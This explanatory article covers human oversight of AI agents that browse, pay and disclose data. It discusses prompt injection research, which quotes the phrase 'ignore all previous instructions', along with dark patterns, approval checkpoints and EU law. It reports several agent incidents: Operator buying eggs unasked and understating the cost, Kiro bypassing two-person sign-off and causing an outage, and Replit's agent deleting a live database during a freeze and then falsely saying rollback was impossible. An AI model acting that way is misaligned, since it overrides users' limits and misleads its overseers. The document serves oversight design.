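# Human oversight checkpoints for AI agents that browse, pay and disclose information

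## How an agent acts on outside data and where a person can check it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and uses tools that change things outside the conversation. A chatbot can answer a question about hotels, but an agent can also open a hotel's website, fill in the booking form and pay. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to a browser, an email account or a company's internal systems. Agents read external data, meaning anything that neither their user nor their developer wrote, such as web pages, incoming emails, customer reviews and the output of other programs. Strangers write nearly all of this data, and some of them expect agents to read it.

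A mistake in a conversation usually remains text on a screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, that the same mistake can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer once an agent works on live accounts. Designers therefore build in checkpoints where a person or a program can inspect, change or stop what happens, but they disagree about where to put them. A long task may take dozens of actions, almost all of them harmless, and supervising every one would defeat the purpose of delegating the task.

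### The agent's cycle

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's answer. In its example, an agent transcribes the receipts from a business trip and submits them as an expense claim, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent has no record of the limit, so it pauses and asks whether it may fetch the company expense policy before trying again.

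Spelled out, the cycle has seven steps, and each leaves room for a check.

| Step | What the agent does | What a check can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the task | Takes in the request and its limits | The user narrows the request and the accounts within reach |
| Plan | Breaks the goal into steps | The user reads and edits the plan |
| Read external data | Opens pages, messages and files | A program restricts the sources and scans what arrives |
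| Choose an action | Proposes a click, a payment or a message | A person or a second model says yes or no |
| Act | Carries out the proposal | The user watches, pauses or takes over |
| Read the result | Takes in the new page or the error | A program compares the outcome with the request |
| Report | Tells the user what it did | The user reads the record and reverses what can still be reversed |

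The four steps from reading data to reading the result repeat many times within one task. The others may happen only once.

Google has put checks at most of these points in the agent that runs inside its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that scans every page the agent sees for planted instructions, and a gating function that lets the agent visit a new site only if it is relevant to the task. A separate model then compares each action the agent proposes with the user's stated goal and can veto it. That model receives a description of the action but none of the page's raw text, so instructions planted on the page cannot reach it directly. This model is a machine reviewer, which is a separate model or program that judges each proposed action before it runs.

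Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a stored password, or takes a step such as making a purchase or sending a message. These safeguards differ in strength. A fixed list triggers the question for banking and medical sites, but for purchases and messages Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", because software first has to recognise the step as sensitive. The user can follow each step in a work log as it happens and stop the agent at any time.

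Chen and colleagues reduce the human side of all this to five oversight surfaces that recur across the systems they surveyed:

- Plan preview shows the intended course of work before anything consequential happens.
- Step confirmation halts the agent when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.
- Interrupt, pause or takeover lets a person break in; in a takeover, the person carries out the next steps.
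- Action explanation gives the agent's grounds for a step.
- Reversible-action preference steers the agent towards drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows.

Preferring reversible actions doesn't detect errors, but it means that errors found in a later check can still be undone. An explanation helps a person judge a step, but it comes from the same model that planted text may already have misled. Chen and colleagues want the amount of oversight to depend on an action's impact. In their view, a log and a later check may be enough for ordinary browsing, while high-impact actions generally call for a preview or explicit approval, where a person accepts or rejects one proposed action.

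### Where bad actions come from

A person reviewing an agent's actions can only catch problems that are visible at that checkpoint. So it matters how a bad action arose, and whether someone looking at the same page as the agent could have seen the cause.

**Prompt injection** is text planted in external data that the agent takes as an instruction. Chen and colleagues write an agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), that chooses an action a at step t based on the agent's internal state h, its latest observation o, a goal g and a set of constraints c. The goal comes from the user, but the observation comes from whoever wrote the page. A language model receives instructions and outside material in one stretch of text, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to the lack of any reliable boundary between the two.

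A person looking at the page would usually not see the planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, added finds from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 10,779 were in parts of a page that browsers never display. The researchers loaded the pages containing the other 4,608 in a real browser. They found 2,703 instructions hidden, for instance by text in the same colour as its background, and 236 in plain view; the rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the instructions whose visibility they could determine were visible to a person. The security company Zscaler also found hidden instructions in two live campaigns, one of them a payment scam, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets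 AI Agents*.

The figure leaves out planted requests written in ordinary polite prose, the kind an author might leave visible, because the researchers searched for stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Most of the instructions they found were aimed at programs that harvest web pages, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing such text, the models obeyed it in 81 of 5,200 runs, though summarising a page is a gentler test than letting an agent act on it.

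**False facts planted in data** contain no command. A listing gives the wrong distance to the station, or an email invents a company policy, and the agent draws a sensible conclusion from it. A person who doesn't already know the facts can read every word and still miss the cause, because nothing on the page marks it as untrue. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. For a program that filters incoming text, catching these attacks becomes as hard as catching a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

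**Dark patterns** are interfaces designed to steer whoever uses them into a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, distinguish them from planted instructions because they also work through prominence, layout and the order of steps. In one of their trials, an agent was asked to subscribe to a content creator. It assumed that consent to personalised advertising was required and ticked the box without asking the user.

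A person can see the ticked box on the screen but may still miss it. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and compared 29 people with five agents. Both people and agents avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. They avoided cruder devices, such as fake reviews and wording that shames the user for declining, more than 85 percent of the time. The participants did the tasks themselves, and spotting these patterns while watching an agent may be easier or harder.

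A **misread request** comes from how the agent interprets the user's words, not from the page it reads. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its programming agent, describes a user who wrote "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Someone else looking at the same list wouldn't notice the mistake, but the user knows which job was meant and could catch it immediately if the name appeared before the deletion.

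**Initiative beyond what the user authorised** can occur even when the agent understands the request. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about 31 dollars on his card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 reported incidents and classes 261 of them as boundary violations, in which the system did more, or reached further, than the user understood they had delegated. This broad category includes an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional portrait, and the system was working largely on its own in only 91 of the 261 cases. Because the collection consists of incidents the press noticed, it cannot be used to estimate how often such violations happen. In the egg case, the shop's page was in order, so checking it alone would not have revealed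 that the agent was about to buy what it had only been asked to find. To notice that, a person needs to see the request and the proposed action side by side.

Anthropic lists one further cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not see this in practice.

One incident can have several causes. Chen and colleagues imagine an agent that must download a single invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner contains an instruction to export the full session history, the agent has needlessly broad permission to upload files, and the upload requires no approval. The harm becomes visible at the upload, but the conditions for it arose earlier, some before the task began.

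### A hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user gives an agent access to their email and a saved card, and asks it to book one night in a hotel for under 300 dollars and send the hotel the guest's passport details. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar task, in which an attacker has planted instructions in a comment or review on a holiday listing.

The agent plans to search for hotels, compare them, book one, find the passport in the mailbox and send the details. A user who previews this plan would be right to approve it. The agent then opens several listings, and one of them, at 260 dollars, introduces an instruction to send all guest documents to an email address that does not belong to the hotel. The instruction is written in the same colour as its background, so a user looking at the listing sees only photographs and a price.

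The agent picks that hotel and proposes the payment. The confirmation request shows a real hotel and a correct amount within budget, so the user rightly approves it. After the booking goes through, the agent reads the receipt, finds the passport scan in the mailbox and drafts a message. The draft's recipient line is the first place where a person could see the effect of the planted instruction, and by then the user has already given two sound approvals.

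If the agent asks for confirmation before sending, the user has one chance to notice that the address is wrong. They could easily miss it, since most guests have never seen their hotel's email address and would have to look it up. The rest of the request is unlikely to alert them, because they did ask the agent to send passport details. Without that confirmation, the first visible sign of trouble is a message that has already been sent. That leaves no intervention window, the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can prevent the effect. Someone may later work out where the address came from by using the trace, the record of what the agent read, decided and did.

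Problems with other causes would appear at other points in the same booking. A pre-ticked breakfast that raises the price from 285 to 315 dollars appears in the checkout total, where an attentive user can catch it before paying. A false promise of free cancellation may go unnoticed until the guest tries to cancel. If the user had asked for three nights, "under 300 dollars" could mean each night or the whole stay, and the payment request would reveal a misreading. If the agent also attaches a travelling companion's passport, to be helpful, the passport appears in the draft's attachments.

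### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Any check, human or automatic, can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Most of the actions a check stops can be harmless even when its error rates look low. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful and 990 harmless. The check stops 9 of the harmful actions and lets 1 pass, a miss rate of 10 percent. It also stops 99 of the harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Only 9 of the 108 stopped actions, or one in twelve, are harmful. If each stop puts a question to the user, eleven in twelve questions will concern harmless actions. That makes approval fatigue more likely, which is the decline in attention as a person answers many requests that are nearly all harmless.

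A vendor that publishes only a check's miss rate or only its false alarm rate reveals very little about the product. A check can achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false alarm rate of zero by blocking nothing.

Real systems trade false alarms against misses. Anthropic's machine reviewer for its programming agent has a fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, and a slower model that re-examines whatever the filter blocks. Adding the slower model cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases, each one moves that rate by about two points.

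At those rates, the filter alone would block about 84 of the harmless actions among the 1,000 above. The full system would block about 4, but it would let through roughly one more harmful action. Avoiding 80 needless stops may justify missing one more harmful action if it affects a file the user can restore, but probably not if it sends a passport scan to a stranger.

### Four views on where the check belongs

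Some argue that a person should be present when the agent acts, to approve each consequential action or take over. Others would have the user or the developer decide in advance what the agent may do, and let it work freely within those limits. A third proposal is for a machine reviewer to judge every proposed action and refer only the exceptions to a person. The fourth is for a person to read the trace afterwards and undo what went wrong.

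## The case for a person present when the agent acts

People who want a person present when the agent acts usually mean one of two arrangements. In the first, the agent waits for the user's approval before each consequential action, meaning one with effects outside its own workspace, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. In the second, the user watches the agent work, stops it if something looks wrong and takes over if necessary. Both take up time that delegation was meant to save. Supporters argue that this is justified because users know things about their own request that no rule or program contains, and because some mistakes become visible only just before they take effect.

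### Why the user, and why so late

A written request leaves out most of what its author knows. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a columnist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan, and the agent reported one at $13 a month. He was paying $68 and found the offer hard to believe, so he looked in the agent's browser window. The page gave the price as "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. A reviewer who saw only his request and the agent's answer would have had little reason to doubt the figure.

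The user also bears the consequences. The 22 people in the oversight study by Tang and colleagues were happy to let an agent fill in forms or find a setting, but they wanted to make financial and other hard-to-reverse decisions themselves. One would not let it shop at all "because it's my money." Tang and colleagues would similarly leave disclosing personal data and accepting legal terms to people, because these acts involve value judgements and obligations that a machine shouldn't take on alone.

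If the agent asks the user immediately before it acts, it has finished reading and choosing, so its request can name the actual amount, recipient and attachments. These details don't exist when the user reads the plan, and they may be impossible to change after the action. A planted instruction, a pre-ticked box and a misread request can all lead to a wrong recipient or total, and a user who knows the right one can catch the error without knowing its cause.

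An agent working alone may notice a problem and carry on. Tang and colleagues ran six agents through 16 mock websites, each containing one dark pattern. Judging by their written reasoning, none of the agents recognised more than six of the manipulations, and they often carried on as before when they did recognise one. Agents built on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a ticked box that shared the user's information and left it alone because it was already ticked. The Claude agent also noticed an extra item in the shopping cart and went on to the checkout anyway. When people did the same task, 70 percent corrected the order. Tang and colleagues blame training that rewards finishing a task and rarely penalises an unsafe shortcut. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

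### How a product decides when to ask

Each product needs a way to identify the steps that warrant checking with a person. Makers use a fixed list of action types, a rule attached to a tool, or the model's own judgement, and many products combine these methods.

ChatGPT asks the user before sharing personal information, making a purchase or deleting something, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's browsing products have changed quickly. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's browsing abilities in 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent* help page. It also scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved the browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

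MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before using a site. Users can instead let the software approve sites after checking their relevance and risk, or always allow access, which OpenAI discourages. Consequential actions still need separate confirmation under any of these settings.

Claude's extension for the Chrome browser has a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, a user can allow a single action, decline it, or always allow actions on that site. Even on an always-allowed site, Claude needs explicit approval for protected actions, such as downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information. A user tired of the questions can therefore switch most of them off and still be asked about some important actions. But such a list covers only the harms its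 writers foresaw, and Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions on a site with standing permission.

A rule attached to a tool is easier to enforce because the request for approval depends on which function the agent calls, so the model doesn't have to recognise that the step matters. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents from Amazon's cloud division AWS, a company's developers provide the functions an agent can call and mark the ones that need approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an assistant that handles employees' leave. It can look up someone's remaining days without asking, but the function that books leave runs only after the employee presses "Confirm".

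AWS also offers a version called "return of control", in which the user can correct the action. The agent prepares the request and passes it to the company's own application, which shows it as an editable form and carries out whatever the user submits. In AWS's example, an employee requesting leave notices that it would start on a Sunday and changes the date. With a yes-or-no question, they would have had to refuse and explain the problem to the agent. However, the agent no longer checks the final values, so if the employee changes three days to 100, only the application can reject the request.

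Browsing agents can't easily use this method. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains that Operator used the actions a mouse and keyboard allow. For such an agent, ordering groceries and enlarging a photograph are both clicks. A rule based on clicks alone would require approval for both or neither, so software has to work out from the page which click places an order. The same difficulty explains why Google's Chrome agent follows a fixed list for banking sites but only tries to pause before a purchase.

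Letting the model judge when to ask the user covers situations that nobody thought to list, such as an ambiguous request. Of the six agents that Tang and colleagues tested, only the two built for operating a computer, Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, stopped to ask the user. The other four, built from general-purpose language models, gave up only when they couldn't finish. Operator asked before accepting terms of service, opening an account or sharing a location, but participants were frustrated that it didn't ask which of several suitable products the user preferred.

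A more serious weakness of relying on the model's judgement is that the model still decides whether to tell the user about its next step, even if it has misunderstood the task or planted text has misled it.

### A request that never came

A Washington Post columnist used OpenAI's Operator to search for cheap eggs. OpenAI's policy was that Operator should get the user's confirmation before any purchase. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on one grocery site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. The columnist walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card's app alerted him to a purchase.

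The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests this was not the only time. The company also promised stricter confirmation requirements for transactions.

If the columnist had stayed at his desk, he could have seen the checkout page and stopped the order. But he had asked Operator to do a search, and users have little reason to keep watching a search. He had also signed in to the grocery services so that Operator could compare prices, without considering that this gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

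Even a request for confirmation might have misinformed him. Operator later reported the total as 19.68 dollars, probably because the checkout page obscured some fees. A request with that figure would have understated the cost by more than a third. He would presumably still have refused, since he had never asked Operator to buy anything, but a user who did want eggs could have approved an incorrect price.

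A formal approval procedure can fail in the same way. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon's programming agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Both Operator and Kiro could act without the approval. Bedrock's marked functions are safer in this respect because the software holds the action back until the answer arrives.

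### Watching and taking over

A person watching the agent can step in even if it doesn't ask for approval. On highly sensitive sites such as banks, OpenAI's Operator used a "watch mode" that required the user to actively supervise its browser window and stopped the agent if they didn't. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, Atlas also paused on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching.

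The current desktop app also lets the user follow the work directly. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, and that ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. For the cloud browser, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to follow progress in the conversation and check the result before relying on it. A progress report is useful, but the columnist discovered the misread internet price only because he looked at the page itself.

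Takeover lets the user carry out a step correctly themselves, as well as veto it. Operator handed back control when it got stuck. It also prompted users to type their passwords into its browser, and stopped recording the browser while they typed. An agent that has never held a password can't disclose it, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. Once the user has signed in, however, the agent can act within the account and reach whatever is stored there.

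The main drawback of watching an agent is that it takes as long as the task. Watching for two minutes on a bank's website may be worthwhile, but few people will watch an agent compare flights for an hour. A watcher is also not always ready to act. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on automation in which better-performing systems left people less prepared to take over. Attempts to stop the agent can also fail. Wang and colleagues list failed interventions and handovers as one of the 12 types of failure in their collection.

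### What people do while they watch

Tang and colleagues tested human oversight on the same 16 mock sites. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone, such as buying a product, subscribing to a creator or posting a comment, and oversaw Operator, the agent that had done best without supervision, on another eight. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

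For the oversight tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator's browser beside its written plan. They could pause the recording to simulate a confirmation request. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. After each task, they filled in a questionnaire and explained their reasoning in an interview.

The table shows how many participants avoided each design. The third column shows what Operator had done earlier, when it worked without supervision.

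| Design | What the site does | Operator unsupervised | People alone | People overseeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Selects a harmful setting in advance | Asked the user | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | Words a choice confusingly | Asked the user | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure | Demands more personal data than the task needs | Asked the user | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | Makes relevant details look irrelevant | Asked the user | 20% | 33% |
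| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | Asked the user | 40% | 25% |
| Hiding information | Adds an item to the cart unannounced | Avoided it | 70% | 100% |
| Bait and switch | Delivers something other than the option promised | Avoided it | 70% | 92% |
| Nagging | Interrupts repeatedly | Avoided it | 83% | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses wording or images to stir feelings | Avoided it | 83% | 100% |
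| Visual manipulation | Gives one option undue prominence | Avoided it | 91% | 100% |
| Scarcity and popularity claims | Exaggerates demand or low stock | Avoided it | 91% | 100% |
| Social proof | Misrepresents what other people did | Avoided it | 100% | 91% |
| Adding steps, choice overload, urgency, shaming | Lengthen, crowd or hurry the task, or embarrass the user | Avoided all four | 100% each | 100% each |

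Tang and colleagues' figures show that people did better with oversight in ten of the 16 tasks, tied at 100 percent in four and did worse in two. The paper says they did better in 14, but that is the number in which they did no worse. The average rate across the 16 tasks rises from 72 to 85 percent with oversight. Each task's rate rests on only about 11 people, so one person can move it by roughly nine points, and the declines for social proof and forced registration could easily be chance.

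Much of the improvement came from participants' tendency to step in at the first unexpected move, such as when Operator accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Many then ended the task and so avoided a trick they had never identified. Noticing that an agent has skipped something takes less expertise than explaining what is wrong with a page, which supports having a person watch live. But every site in the study contained a manipulation, and abandoning a fictional purchase had no real consequences, so the experiment can't show how often such cautious people would stop a harmless task.

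Operator also accounted for some of the improvement. It had avoided 11 of the designs without supervision, and on those the average avoidance rate rose from 90 percent for people alone to 98 percent with oversight. On the other five, where it had stopped to ask, the average rose from 33 to 54 percent. If the recordings followed the same course as the unsupervised runs, people still fell for the trick almost half the time in the tasks where the agent had left the decision to them.

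That result qualifies the study's more encouraging observation that participants almost always examined an action before confirming it when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. People can examine a request carefully and still approve a bad one. An experiment with 1,053 testers measured this risk directly. Habit may play a part. One participant accepted the needless registration because "some websites require you to create login credentials in order to post".

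Participants also reported noticing manipulations less often when they oversaw the agent. They said they noticed none in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, this seven-point gap could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest how watching an agent might narrow what a person notices.

Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected and overlooked the manipulation applied to other products. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one person said. Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then revisited the site, suspected the bags were too small and said they would have chosen differently. Missing a false claim about a product the agent ignores may do no harm, but users lose out when they never see a better product,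 and they cannot discover that loss by following the agent's path.

The split screen also made the agent harder to oversee. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the plan and the browser, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice because the interface showed its actions but not its reasons. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product and asked the researcher whether that was right. Participants put effort into working out the agent's intentions that they could have used to examine the website.

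We can't tell from the recordings how people would behave with a live agent. Participants couldn't take over and correct a step. They also had no money at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own card. But they may have been more attentive than live users, because the session was supervised, lasted about an hour and had none of the long waits of live use, like the one during which the owner of the eggs left his computer.

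### What a request has to show

A user who looks carefully can still approve the wrong action if the request omits the fact that would reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no question isn't enough. They want confirmations to show which parts of a page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it found, preferably as marks on the page so that the user doesn't have to watch two panels. One participant wanted something simpler, a choice among the top three products before the agent went ahead.

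For the hotel booking, such a request would show where the agent found the email address for the passport scan, and many guests would hesitate if they saw that the address came from invisible text in a listing. The egg purchase suggests that a payment request should also take its amount from the shop's final total, because an agent that has misread the page will repeat the mistake in its summary.

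Because more information takes longer to read, Tang and colleagues want details to appear only when they bear on the decision. They also want controls such as pause and undo to take little effort. Better requests may still lose their effect with repetition. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the intended scrutiny.

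### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

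These requirements resemble live watching more than approval of each action. The article requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it, though the article allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

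Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the legal consequences of this duty, including the uneven division of responsibility between the companies that develop a system and those that use it. Awareness alone may achieve little, since Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recognised a dark pattern and still fell for it.

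Most agents that browse and shop will probably fall outside these rules. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, and its high-risk requirements apply only to an agent that counts as high-risk, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains. One route into that class is through products such as machines or devices that already need an outside safety assessment. The other is a list of specific uses in eight areas:

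- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that books hotels would not.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent advertised for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Developers can't avoid the classification by adding an approval button either, because the Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It would also assess linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

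None of these oversight duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Until those dates, and for most consumer agents after them, Article 14 leaves makers to decide when an agent must stop and ask.

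## The case for deciding in advance what the agent may do

A request for approval at the checkout often interrupts users who are doing something else, and the order is on hold until they answer. Advocates of deciding in advance would ask before the work starts, when there is no hurry and the user has a handful of decisions to make instead of dozens. The user can then review the agent's plan, limit what it can access, or specify which outside data it may rely on.

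### Editing a plan with the agent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft in which the user and the agent plan the work together. The user types a request, and the software asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a list of steps in ordinary language. If the user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a subject, one step might be to search for the papers and another to write the file. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or type what is wrong with the plan and get a new draft. No step runs until the user accepts the plan. If the agent later finds that the plan won't work, it needs the user's consent to a new one.

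Correcting a misunderstanding at the planning stage can keep the agent from spending minutes or hours on the wrong task. Users may also know things that the agent doesn't. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one and changes the shop. The researchers also hoped that an agreed plan would let people watch the agent less closely afterwards.

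Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each. Seven edited plans before the work started, usually to add personal preferences, and one called this their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective. Ten changed the plan while the agent was working, which suggests that people don't know everything they want in advance. These changes had mixed success, and three participants complained that the agent didn't incorporate theirs.

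The plans were also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used. For the hotel booking, two steps might be "find and book a hotel under 300 dollars" and "send the hotel the passport details". A user reviewing such a plan could catch a wrong approach, such as booking through a site they distrust, but not a wrong total or recipient.

### Do people catch bad plans?

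Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to permit a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The first figure is good evidence that people read the plans, since they would not reject so many if they were accepting by reflex.

We can't tell from the 39 percent rejection rate whether users reject the right plans. A user who rejected plans at random could produce the same rate. Some users probably rejected sound plans because they wanted a different approach. The rejection rate for single commands may be only 3 percent partly because most of them are routine, while a plan for a large change contains much more to disagree with. To calculate a miss rate, we'd need to know which plans were bad.

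*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a flight. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, and about half could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out, which made four groups. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

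Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But being able to edit did not make people better at telling which plans to trust. Across the four groups, 75 to 97 percent judged the sound plans correctly, and only 3 to 27 percent judged the flawed ones correctly.

Those last figures overstate how gullible people were, because He and colleagues compared each person's trust with an expert's grade for the plan, not with the outcome. Anyone who trusted the credit card plan counted as mistaken because it got a middling grade, even though it led to the right outcome in 78 percent of the runs in which nobody intervened.

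The currency task is a fairer test. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so the unedited plan never worked. In the two groups that couldn't edit it, 80 and 89 percent of people trusted it anyway. The tutorial had explained the rule about steps, but in the groups that could edit the plan, only 10 and 13 percent got the right result.

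Editing also made sound plans worse. Average grades for the three plans that began with a perfect 5 fell to between 4.3 and 4.8, and the alarm-setting task succeeded less often when people could edit its plan.

A sound plan did not guarantee correct execution either. The plan for a trip to Japan earned full marks, but the assistant then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6 percent of runs were correct without human intervention, compared with about 23 percent when people could check individual actions. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning, though most of the differences they measured were too small to rule out chance.

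The model was old even in 2025, and the participants had only a bonus of a few pence at stake. Newer models make fewer planning errors, but they also write more convincingly, which may not help people catch the errors that remain. People trusted the flawed plans, He and colleagues suspect, because the plans were tidy and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for finished work, where people who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the agent's reasonable process.

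### The plan comes before the hostile page

Even a reviewer who never misjudged a plan would have approved the hotel booking plan, because the agent hadn't yet opened the listing that contained the planted instruction.

Magentic-UI may search the web while it drafts a plan, so a hostile instruction planted on a page could shape the plan before the user sees it. The user would at least have a chance to spot a strange step when reviewing the plan.

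A stricter design stops the plan from changing in response to anything the agent reads. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence, CaMeL, that works this way. A planted command can't add a step to such a plan, but the agent can no longer do tasks in which the next step depends on what it finds, such as working through an emailed to-do list. The plan also doesn't fix the values used in its steps, so a hostile listing can supply the address for "Send the passport to the hotel's address" without changing the plan.

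### Telling an agent not to and making sure it can't

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from the software company Replit. His project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

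For a language model, an instruction to freeze changes is one more piece of text to take into account. It makes a deletion less likely, but this agent could still delete the live database because it was connected to it. Under its chief executive, Amjad Masad, Replit responded by beginning to separate the development database from the live one automatically, so that an agent with access only to the development database couldn't delete live data, whatever it had read or misunderstood. The company also started work on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risking their code.

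Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from their 695 incidents that what a person can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how someone has set the agent up, as well as on its model. This supports making careful decisions before the agent starts work. But all 12 of their failure types occurred among closely supervised systems as well as largely independent ones, so close supervision doesn't rule out any of them.

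People can enforce limits on browsing agents too. Magentic-UI gives the agent its own browser, separate from the user's, so it doesn't start with the user's saved logins. Users can also list the sites the agent may visit, and it needs explicit approval to go anywhere else. A spending limit on a card restricts payments in the same way. OpenAI's Operator couldn't have bought eggs if it had compared prices without access to the columnist's saved cards. But an agent without a card can't book a hotel either, so the user still has to decide which powers the task requires.

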